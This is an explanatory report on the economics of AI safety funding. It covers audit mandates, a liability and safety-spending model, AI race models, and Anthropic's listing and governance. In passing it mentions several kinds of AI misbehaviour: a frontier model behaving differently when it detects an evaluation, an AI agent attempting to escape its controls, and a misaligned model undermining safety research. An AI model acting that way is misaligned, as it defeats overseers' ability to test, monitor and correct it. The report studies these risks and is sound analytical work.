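Supporters of mandates argue that good evaluators will not appear until they can count on customers. The European think tank interface wanted the code of practice to require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. It also recommended accrediting assessors so that developers would trust them with sensitive information. The final code contains a similar exemption, but also exempts models that resemble ones already shown to be safe.

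Critics expect companies to buy the cheapest document that satisfies the rule. An industry submission on a draft of the code warned that frequent reports would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. Christoph, who supports strong enforcement, also warns that the European system could produce paperwork with no useful safety information.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Requiring an independent audit does little if companies can decide that the rule does not apply to them. The New York law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

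Even an established audit market can produce weak checks. American inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors target risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. But auditors have detailed standards and decades of experience, while AI evaluators do not yet agree on how to show that a model is safe.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how a mandate works can matter more than whether it exists. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund,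 and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Regulators could copy much of this for AI by assigning evaluators, paying them from a fund that developers finance, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. An evaluator would then have little reason to please the developer, and a developer could not save money by choosing a weaker test. Repeating a test is harder for AI than for factory smoke, because a frontier model may behave differently when it detects an evaluation, and two competent teams may disagree about what a result means. Repeat testing works best for narrower questions, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet.

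## How each outcome changes the incentive to pay for safety

Laws, insurers and large buyers can make a company pay for some oversight, but the company decides how much more to spend. High profits give a developer more reason to spend on preventing a disaster, because it has more to lose in one. But it may also have more to lose if safety work slows it down and a rival gets ahead.

A small model can combine these effects. Its numbers are made up for illustration, so the comparisons between companies matter more than the amounts.

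### What a developer stands to lose

Suppose a developer spends s billion dollars on safety, and each extra dollar reduces the risk of disaster by a little less than the one before. If a disaster happens, the developer loses a fraction λ of its franchise value F (the present value of its expected future profits), because customers leave or regulators restrict it. It also pays a share ℓ of the harm H to everyone else, through damages and fines. Its total expected cost is:

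```
C(s) = s + p0 · exp(−ks) · (λF + ℓH)
```

The developer should stop spending when one more dollar on safety saves only a dollar of expected losses:

```
1 = k · p0 · exp(−ks) · (λF + ℓH)

s* = (1/k) · ln[ k · p0 · (λF + ℓH) ],  or zero if this is negative
```

The example uses these values:

- **p0 = 10%** is the chance of disaster if the developer spends nothing.
- **k = 0.5** means that each extra $1 billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk.
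- **λ = 0.3** means that a disaster destroys 30% of the developer's franchise value.
- **ℓ = 1%** is the share of the outside harm that the developer pays for.
- **H = $1,000 billion** is the outside harm.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable developer, F = $1,000 billion | $310 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.6% |
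| Commoditised developer, F = $50 billion | $25 billion | $0.45 billion | 8% |
| Everyone outside the company | $1,000 billion | $7.8 billion | 0.2% |

The profitable developer spends about 12 times as much on safety as the commoditised one, mostly to protect its future profits. It still spends less than the harm to others would justify. A developer worth less than about $33 billion would spend nothing on safety.

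The low value of ℓ reflects a common problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties.

The amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. If the initial chance of disaster were 1%, the profitable developer would spend $0.9 billion and the commoditised one would spend nothing. If each $1 billion removed only about 10% of the remaining risk, the profitable developer would spend $11.3 billion and the commoditised one would spend nothing. The profitable developer spends more in every case, as long as a disaster destroys the same fraction of each company's value.

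That fraction could differ between the two developers. Suppose the profitable developer would lose only 5% of its value in a disaster because its customers find it hard to leave, while the commoditised developer would lose everything because its customers can switch in a day. A disaster would then cost each company $50 billion in lost value and $10 billion in payments for outside harm, so each would spend $2.2 billion on safety. Lock-in can therefore raise a developer's profits while weakening its reason to prevent accidents.

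A commoditised model business may also belong to a rich company such as Google or Meta. If the parent is worth $3 trillion and would lose 5% of its value in a disaster, it should spend about $4.2 billion on safety, even if the model business is worth only $50 billion. Low profits on models are therefore more worrying when the developers are stand-alone companies.

The overall risk of a disaster also depends on the number of developers. If five commoditised developers each have an 8% chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%. Smaller developers might each carry less risk, but if each of the five started with a 2% risk, none would spend anything on safety, and the combined chance would still be nearly 10%.

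### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Making developers pay for more of the harm raises their spending on safety, but a company's value limits the effect. If ℓ rises from 1% to 20%, the profitable developer's spending rises to $6.4 billion. The commoditised developer's spending would rise to $4.75 billion if its owners could lose $215 billion. They can lose only the $50 billion the company is worth, so it spends $1.8 billion.

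Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. Shavell finds that under this rule, people with very few assets take no care, and that once assets pass a certain level, care increases with wealth.

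A negligence rule can work better, because a company that takes the required care pays no damages. If the law required $3.5 billion of safety spending, the commoditised developer would comply. Its expected total cost would be $3.76 billion, compared with $3.83 billion if it spent $1.8 billion and risked losing the whole company. If the law required $7.8 billion, ignoring the standard would be cheaper. A court would also have to know how much care was reasonable, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to make a model safe.

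Another remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for it in frontier AI because competition is driving developers to neglect catastrophic risks, and insurers could enforce a minimum level of safety. Suppose the developer in the example had to insure all $1,000 billion of outside harm, and the insurer could check its safety work and charged only for average losses. The developer would spend about $7.8 billion on safety and pay a premium of about $2 billion. If it left the risk at 8%, the premium would be $80 billion, more than the company is worth.

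For insurance to give a developer a reason to pay for safety, the insurer has to be able to see what the developer does. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, training them better will not lower the premium. The company may then train them less than it would if its own $200 million were at risk. An AI insurer would have similar trouble judging the quality of a developer's safety research.

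Shavell (2005) also studied rules that require a minimum level of assets. Such a rule keeps out companies that could not pay for an accident, but it also excludes some that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. If AI developers needed $1 trillion in assets, only a few companies could stay in the market.

### When safety costs time

So far, the only cost of safety has been money. Testing can also delay a product, and computers that run safety experiments cannot train the next model. Suppose each $1 billion of safety work delays the developer enough to cost it a fraction δ of its franchise value. Each unit of safety then costs 1 + δF, and the formula becomes:

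```
s* = (1/k) · ln[ k · p0 · (λF + ℓH) / (1 + δF) ]
```

| Value lost to delay per $1 billion of safety work | Profitable developer | Commoditised developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.5 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 0.1% | $4.1 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 1% | $0.7 billion | Nothing |

Both developers spend less on safety when safety work causes delays. The profitable developer cuts its spending by more dollars because each delay costs it more, but it still spends more than the commoditised one.

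Higher profits reduce safety spending only if they raise the cost of delay faster than the loss in a disaster. In the formula, this happens when δℓH is greater than λ. With the original 1% share of outside harm, δ would have to exceed 3%, and at that level neither company would spend anything on safety.

The result can reverse when liability is high. Suppose developers must pay for 20% of the outside harm and δ is 1%.

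| Franchise value | Spending if the developer could pay in full | Spending if it cannot lose more than it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $300 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

The most valuable developer now spends less on safety than the middle one, because both can pay the damages but a delay costs the most valuable developer more. The smallest developer still spends the least, because it couldn't pay most of the damages it would owe. So safety spending could suffer if a developer's profits are either too low or too high.

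How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on where its profits come from. A developer with long contracts and a secure lead may lose little by waiting a month, but one whose value rests on being the first to automate AI research could lose most of that value. Mowshowitz finds a similar strategy in Anthropic's prospectus, a plan to "close the loop."

### What models of AI races add

The calculation above takes the cost of delay as given. Models of AI races derive it from what rivals do.

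*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which n teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks, and e measures how much a team minds losing to another.

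With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If losing is only half as bad (e = 0.5), two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. In commercial terms, a market is safer when it has fewer competitors and when the runner-up also earns good profits, rather than the winner taking everything. Commoditisation could make losing less bad but leave more companies in the race.

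Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the value a lab keeps in any case from the prize it gets only by winning. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the risk of disaster added up over time) before a lab accepts the delay:

```
Racing lab:               N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π
Common rule for all labs: r
```

- **N** is the number of labs, which is 3 in the main example.
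- **r** is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- **κ** is how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, 0.075 per month.
- **π** is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 50%.

A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%, while labs under a common rule would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.25%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the same formula would give a threshold of 4.5%. Two developers with equal expected profits can therefore behave very differently if one's profit depends more on beating everyone else.

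In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses experts in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%, even without that limit.

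These figures are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at an assumed speed. The contest also accounts for less of the danger when the starting risk is 25%.

Gan also tests the effect of making every lab spend more on safety. When safety research rises from 5% to 25% of each lab's computing power, the labs shift more of the rest from serving customers to capability research. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if the race had not sped up. This is a problem for agreements such as the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

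Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms always go faster when each has more resources, but whether the risk of disaster rises or falls depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical number. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms with few rivals may use extra resources for both safety and speed. Above the critical number, firms keep racing even when they expect success to leave them worse off, because another firm's disaster would hurt them anyway.

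Researchers disagree about whether a large enough danger would make companies slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not. If a disaster would hurt every company equally, each company faces the same loss whether it waits or not, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different result for two companies that can watch and respond to each other. Both race when the risk is low, but they slow down when it is high because racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

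The disagreement is about whether a company can reduce the danger by waiting. Waiting achieves little if a rival will release an equally dangerous system next week, but it could save both companies if the rival would also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms can sustain a slowdown more easily if they bear some of society's losses, which is another argument for liability.

Information about rivals also has different effects in different theoretical models. Armstrong and colleagues find that this information usually increases the danger, because teams that discover they are close take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits AI developers better, since they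 release new AI models every few months.

Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. The firms release early when going first brings a strong advantage. But if each can learn from the other's experience, both may wait for the other to release first.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a single firm should pay for if the aim is to release the system at the right time. The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the combined benefit to itself and its customers. For example, if customers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for 20% of the harm. If it paid for all the harm, it would hold back useful systems because it receives only a fifth of the benefit. By this rule, a commoditised developer that keeps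 very little of the benefit should pay for a very small share of the harm. But the rule covers only when to release a system, and once the system is in use, a developer that pays for only part of the harm will still spend too little on preventing it.

The pressure to cut back on safety may be strongest on companies that are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game have far less at stake than an AI company, but the result suggests that a leader's profits could make the leader more careful and its rivals less so.

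### Evidence from banks and airlines

Banks provide evidence on whether companies that expect large future profits take fewer risks. American banks long paid a fixed rate for deposit insurance, however risky their lending was. Suppose a bank with $3 million of its own capital considers a gamble with equal chances of gaining $10 million and losing $15 million, an average loss of $2.5 million. If the gamble fails, the owners lose their $3 million and the bank's future profits, while the insurance fund covers the other $12 million. The owners therefore come out ahead on average if those future profits are worth less than $7 million.

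Deposit insurance worked well for most of its first 50 years, but serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether competition was the cause. The hypothesis was that competition reduced the value of a bank's charter (its right to operate in a protected market), so banks had less to lose and took more risk by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Keeley found that falling charter values were associated with greater risk.

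Later studies have had mixed results. High interest rates and looser regulation also affected banks in that period, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate. Market power can even increase risk, because a bank with few competitors can charge borrowers more, and a business with large repayments has more reason to take risks.

Airlines are a closer comparison because the risk is physical. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42), though this main estimate was fairly imprecise. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so good management is unlikely to explain both the higher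 profits and the safer flights.

The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines in the study, and the largest showed no clear link between profits and accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may watch them more closely. A frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars from investors could resemble a large airline in its access to money, but so far AI developers have had much less supervision than airlines.

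Rose found no increase in accident risk after airline deregulation in 1978, although critics had feared that price competition would make flying more dangerous. Competition can therefore reduce profits without making an industry less safe, at least when regulators enforce detailed rules and technology keeps improving.

Peter Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News. This is evidence against the idea that safety rises steadily with profits. Every 10% difference from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who are close to a target may cut safety spending to reach it, perhaps without realising. The same pressure could affect a newly listed AI company that is about to miss its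 quarterly forecast.

On balance, these studies support the claim that a company with more to lose is often more careful, but the airline effect is modest, and the illustrative model may exaggerate how much safer a profitable developer would be. Neither industry had a race to invent something that could make every rival obsolete, so the studies don't show how much a large prize would weaken the effect.

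### When other firms or customers keep the profits

Profits that go to independent oversight vendors would support more safety work, but mainly work that buyers can see. Suppose a vendor can spend $10 million either on a better dashboard and faster detection of billing errors, or on detecting rare attempts by an AI agent to escape its controls. A hospital can compare how well vendors catch billing errors in a month's trial, but it will probably never see an escape attempt, so a vendor that spends the money on detecting them will have trouble winning the sale.

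The vendor also has little at stake. If a vendor worth $1 billion misses the warning signs of a trillion-dollar disaster, its owners lose at most $1 billion. A mandate would increase the vendor's sales and profits whether the required tests were easy or difficult, so it has little reason to want difficult ones.

Application companies have a more direct interest in reliability, because their customers blame them for mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build on one developer's AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots. In the model, these companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals.

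The developer may invest too little because it has to bargain over the value it creates. For example, it would not spend $6 million on an improvement that would save the agencies $10 million if it could raise its fees by only $5 million. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one could make the developer unprofitable enough to leave the market. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who are not customers of either company.

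If cloud companies keep the profits, the firms profiting from AI would also have real power over how it runs. A cloud company could require isolated test environments, keep logs that a developer cannot alter, or shut down a system that misbehaves. The largest could also pay substantial damages. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party that has its own assets and can control the company causing the risk, and a cloud company may qualify.

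But cloud companies earn more when customers use more computing. On the Barclays figures, if a safety control reduced usage by 10% at a developer that sells mainly through its API, cloud companies would lose about $1.20 of operating profit for every $100 of the developer's revenue, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A strict cloud company could also lose the developer to a more lenient one, so cloud companies are more likely to enforce controls if all of them face the same rule.

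If customers keep most of the value, each will pay to protect itself, but hardly any will pay to make the underlying model safer for everyone. Suppose the $1,000 billion of harm would fall equally on 10,000 organisations, so that each would lose $100 million. The first $1 billion of safety spending cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to about 6%, which saves each organisation about $3.9 million on average, or $39 billion in total. Yet no organisation would pay $1 billion to save $3.9 million, and each would prefer that the others paid.

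A fee of $100,000 from each organisation would cover the cost. Large buyers could collect the fee through an industry fund or write safety requirements into their contracts, but any organisation that stayed out would still get the benefit. A government can solve that problem with a tax or a levy on AI sales.

Public money can still make AI more dangerous if it goes to the wrong developer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model firms that divide their spending between safety and performance. In their model, subsidising a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only somewhat safer can increase it. One possible reason is that the subsidy narrows the gap between the firms and makes them race harder. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in a public AI project that puts safety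 ahead of speed, which could also encourage private developers to be more careful.

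## Who pays for safety now and which risks the money reaches

No leading AI developer publishes an annual safety budget in dollars. The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing during one week in July 2026. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that developers spend far more on safety than donors or governments do, so total safety spending depends heavily on how much developers earn and how much of it they choose to spend on safety.

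### What developers spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure excludes the wages of safety staff and the computers that serve customers. AI-driven research used about 12%.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. If research used between a third and two-thirds of that, safety work used roughly $200–400 million, or 2–4% of computing spending and 1–2% of revenue. Anthropic gave up more, about $600 million, through price cuts and discounts that quarter.

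The true figure could be higher, because the research total probably excludes the computing used to screen customers' requests for misuse. It could also be lower if Anthropic counts making Claude follow instructions more reliably as safety work, since the company would pay for that anyway to help sell the product.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received that much. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

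Outsiders have tried other measures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staffing in March and concluded that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts safety's share of each company's publications, but its author warns that the link between this and safety's share of resources is doubtful. Developers keep much of their most valuable research secret, so the count probably overstates safety's share.

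The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, not their spending. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. DeepSeek and Mistral give away many of their models, so their grades fit the idea that low profits on models leave less money for safety. But other factors clearly matter too, since xAI's owner, SpaceX, can afford far more safety work than xAI's grade reflects, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

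### Could anyone check a safety budget?

Anthropic published its estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with which model. Each company would then publish how it splits its computing between capability research and other uses. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

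That would be accurate enough to verify a slowdown. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. But if the error is six percentage points of all computing, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share as estimated above, so auditors might not notice if a developer halved its safety work.

Auditors would also have to decide which jobs count as safety. A test that finds a dangerous ability can help researchers improve that ability, and better monitoring of AI agents lets a company run more of them. A developer could meet a quota by relabeling existing work of this kind as safety.

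### Investors, donors and governments

The public figures for other funding sources cover different years and kinds of work, so they cannot be added into a meaningful total.

| Source | Public figure | What the money pays for | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $250 million raised by Goodfire and HiddenLayer in 2026 | Research and products that the companies hope to sell | How much goes to severe risks |
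| Philanthropy | $40 million offered in 2025 by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Grants for technical safety research | Its other grants and those of other donors |
| British government | £100 million in 2023 for the team that became the AI Security Institute | Testing and research | Later budgets and access to public computers |
| American government | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 for its AI safety institute | Testing and standards | Classified testing by security agencies |

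Anthropic's safety computing for a single quarter probably cost more than any of the philanthropic or government programmes in the table. Public institutes have some advantages that their budgets don't reflect, such as access to classified information and no product to sell. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more countries have set up such institutes, but that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

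Commercial investment in safety may be able to grow faster than philanthropic funding. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research estimates that a single programme of automated safety work could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027. AI systems would design, run and improve tests with little human help. He thinks philanthropists should fund more of this work, but expects venture capitalists to move faster.

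### Taking the computing from customers or from research

A developer short of chips can expand safety work only by cutting its other uses of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research.

Taking computing for safety research from customers gives them less service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. The better choice depends on how much customers would gain once the developer finishes its most advanced systems. If they would gain a lot, the computing should come from customers, because they would lose more from a delay. If they would gain little, some should also come from capability research.

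In Gan's main scenario, taking computing from customers and spending it early on safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% starting risk is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that much safety work is possible without slowing capability research, if someone makes customers give up the computing.

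Any developer would find it hard to double its safety computing alone. Suppose half of Anthropic's computing serves customers, the other half goes to research, and safety uses 3% of the total. Doubling safety by taking computing from customers would use another 3% of the total, or 6% of the capacity that earns money. During a shortage, that could reduce sales by about 6%, roughly $1 billion a quarter, and some of the customers who went without would move to a rival.

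### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and they may object to costs like these. Anthropic's legal form gives directors some room to ignore such objections. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law does not specify how much profit directors should give up. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike this balance, so being harmed by an AI system does not give someone the right to bring such a suit.

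The company also divides power in an unusual way.

| Who | What they control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | The trust chooses most of the board |
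| Outside shareholders | Most of the remaining votes | They need a very large stake to enforce the trust's terms |
| Chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy | Decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate | The board and the trust must also approve in some cases |

From his reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. But he thinks the trust is more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Before the prospectus appeared, Fortune (2026) reported concern about another way around the trust, a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use.

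*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that outsiders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, that stake could cost around $100 billion or more. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

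These arrangements protect Anthropic's managers from shareholders who want faster releases, so if Amodei and the other founders decide to pay for safety, shareholders will struggle to stop them. The public gets much less protection if the managers themselves want faster releases, because a founder who valued growth above caution would be equally hard to remove.

The release rules leave a similar gap. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates similar risks. Sharma considers this a real safeguard, but asks who makes sure that managers get the approval before going ahead, and what happens when the managers, the board and the trust disagree.

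### Could Anthropic afford a delay?

As a test for any AI company, Sharma suggests working out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's published commitments allow a rough estimate. It owes $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure by the end of September 2027, or about $17 billion for every 90 days. If the delay also reduced its sales by a quarter, it would lose about $4 billion more. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public.

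Anthropic could therefore pay for several such delays without running out of money. The larger cost would fall on its shareholders, including its own staff. If a delay persuaded investors that a rival had taken the lead and the shares fell by 10%, the company would lose about $150 billion in value. That risk can put a newly listed company under heavy pressure not to pause, even when it has plenty of cash to do so.

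Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. The company has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it wants any limit on the pace of research to cover the whole industry. That is a reasonable commercial position, given how quickly customers move to a better model. It also means Anthropic's wealth will not buy extra time unless its competitors or a government cooperate.

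### Is safety good for sales?

A stock market listing would put less strain on safety spending if the spending paid for itself. inter.capital, an investment firm with an interest in Anthropic's shares, claims that the company's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default supplier for banks, law firms, hospitals and defence customers, which check suppliers' governance before they buy. The claim is plausible, but the effect of governance is hard to separate from the effect of Claude's quality. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when rival models improved, although its governance had not worsened.

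Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic also benefits from believing in its own commitment to safety, because this belief gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the American government. Staff who think their company is the responsible one have less reason to question its growth.

Anthropic has also lost business because of its caution. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.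 Anthropic warns investors that, whatever the courts decide, customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

That dispute is better evidence of willingness to pay than a mission statement, because Anthropic kept its position after the costs became clear. But the dispute was about how customers may use Claude, so it does not show that Anthropic would hold back a more capable model of its own.

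Axios suggested before the listing that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status. The shares rose 17% on the first day, so any discount was small compared with the demand for a stake in AI.

### What the prospectus counts as a risk

Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that its models could act harmfully without human intervention, and that insurers may not have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe. It also says that models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it.

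The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus help protect the company legally, because shareholders have a harder time suing over a danger it has disclosed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the warnings describe harm mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else, such as workers who lose skills because they rely on AI. The prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills.

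His complaint fits the incentive model, in which a developer that bears only part of the harm spends too little on prevention. A public risk statement would not by itself make Anthropic pay for more of the harm, but it could give courts, insurers and lawmakers better evidence for making it do so.

Anthropic reports each year on its progress towards its purpose. The first goal in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Chakravorti thinks the company's disclosures describe effort more than results. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking costly stands but judges its safety culture inadequate in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

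### The critics and the resignations

Some critics think Anthropic's commitments have weakened as its value has grown. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company removed its promise to pause development from its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The company replaced the promise with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025.

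The timing does not prove that investors caused the change. Competition intensified over the same period, and a company with no investors might also have dropped a promise that its rivals never made. An analysis from Fudan University reports a similar suspicion about Anthropic's call in June for an industry-wide pause, which came days after the company reportedly filed confidentially to go public.

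On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure around it, not that it was fake. Coxon also argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

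Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. If nobody knows how to solve the problem, a larger budget would pay for more research but would not guarantee a solution in time.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken and argued that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived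 by trial and error". He objects that this method guarantees failures, which grow as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

OpenAI had no public shareholders when Robinson left, and Anthropic had none when Coxon left. The pressure they describe came from competition between developers, so a stock-market listing can add to it but did not create it. Both men knew only part of their companies' work firsthand, and people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff.

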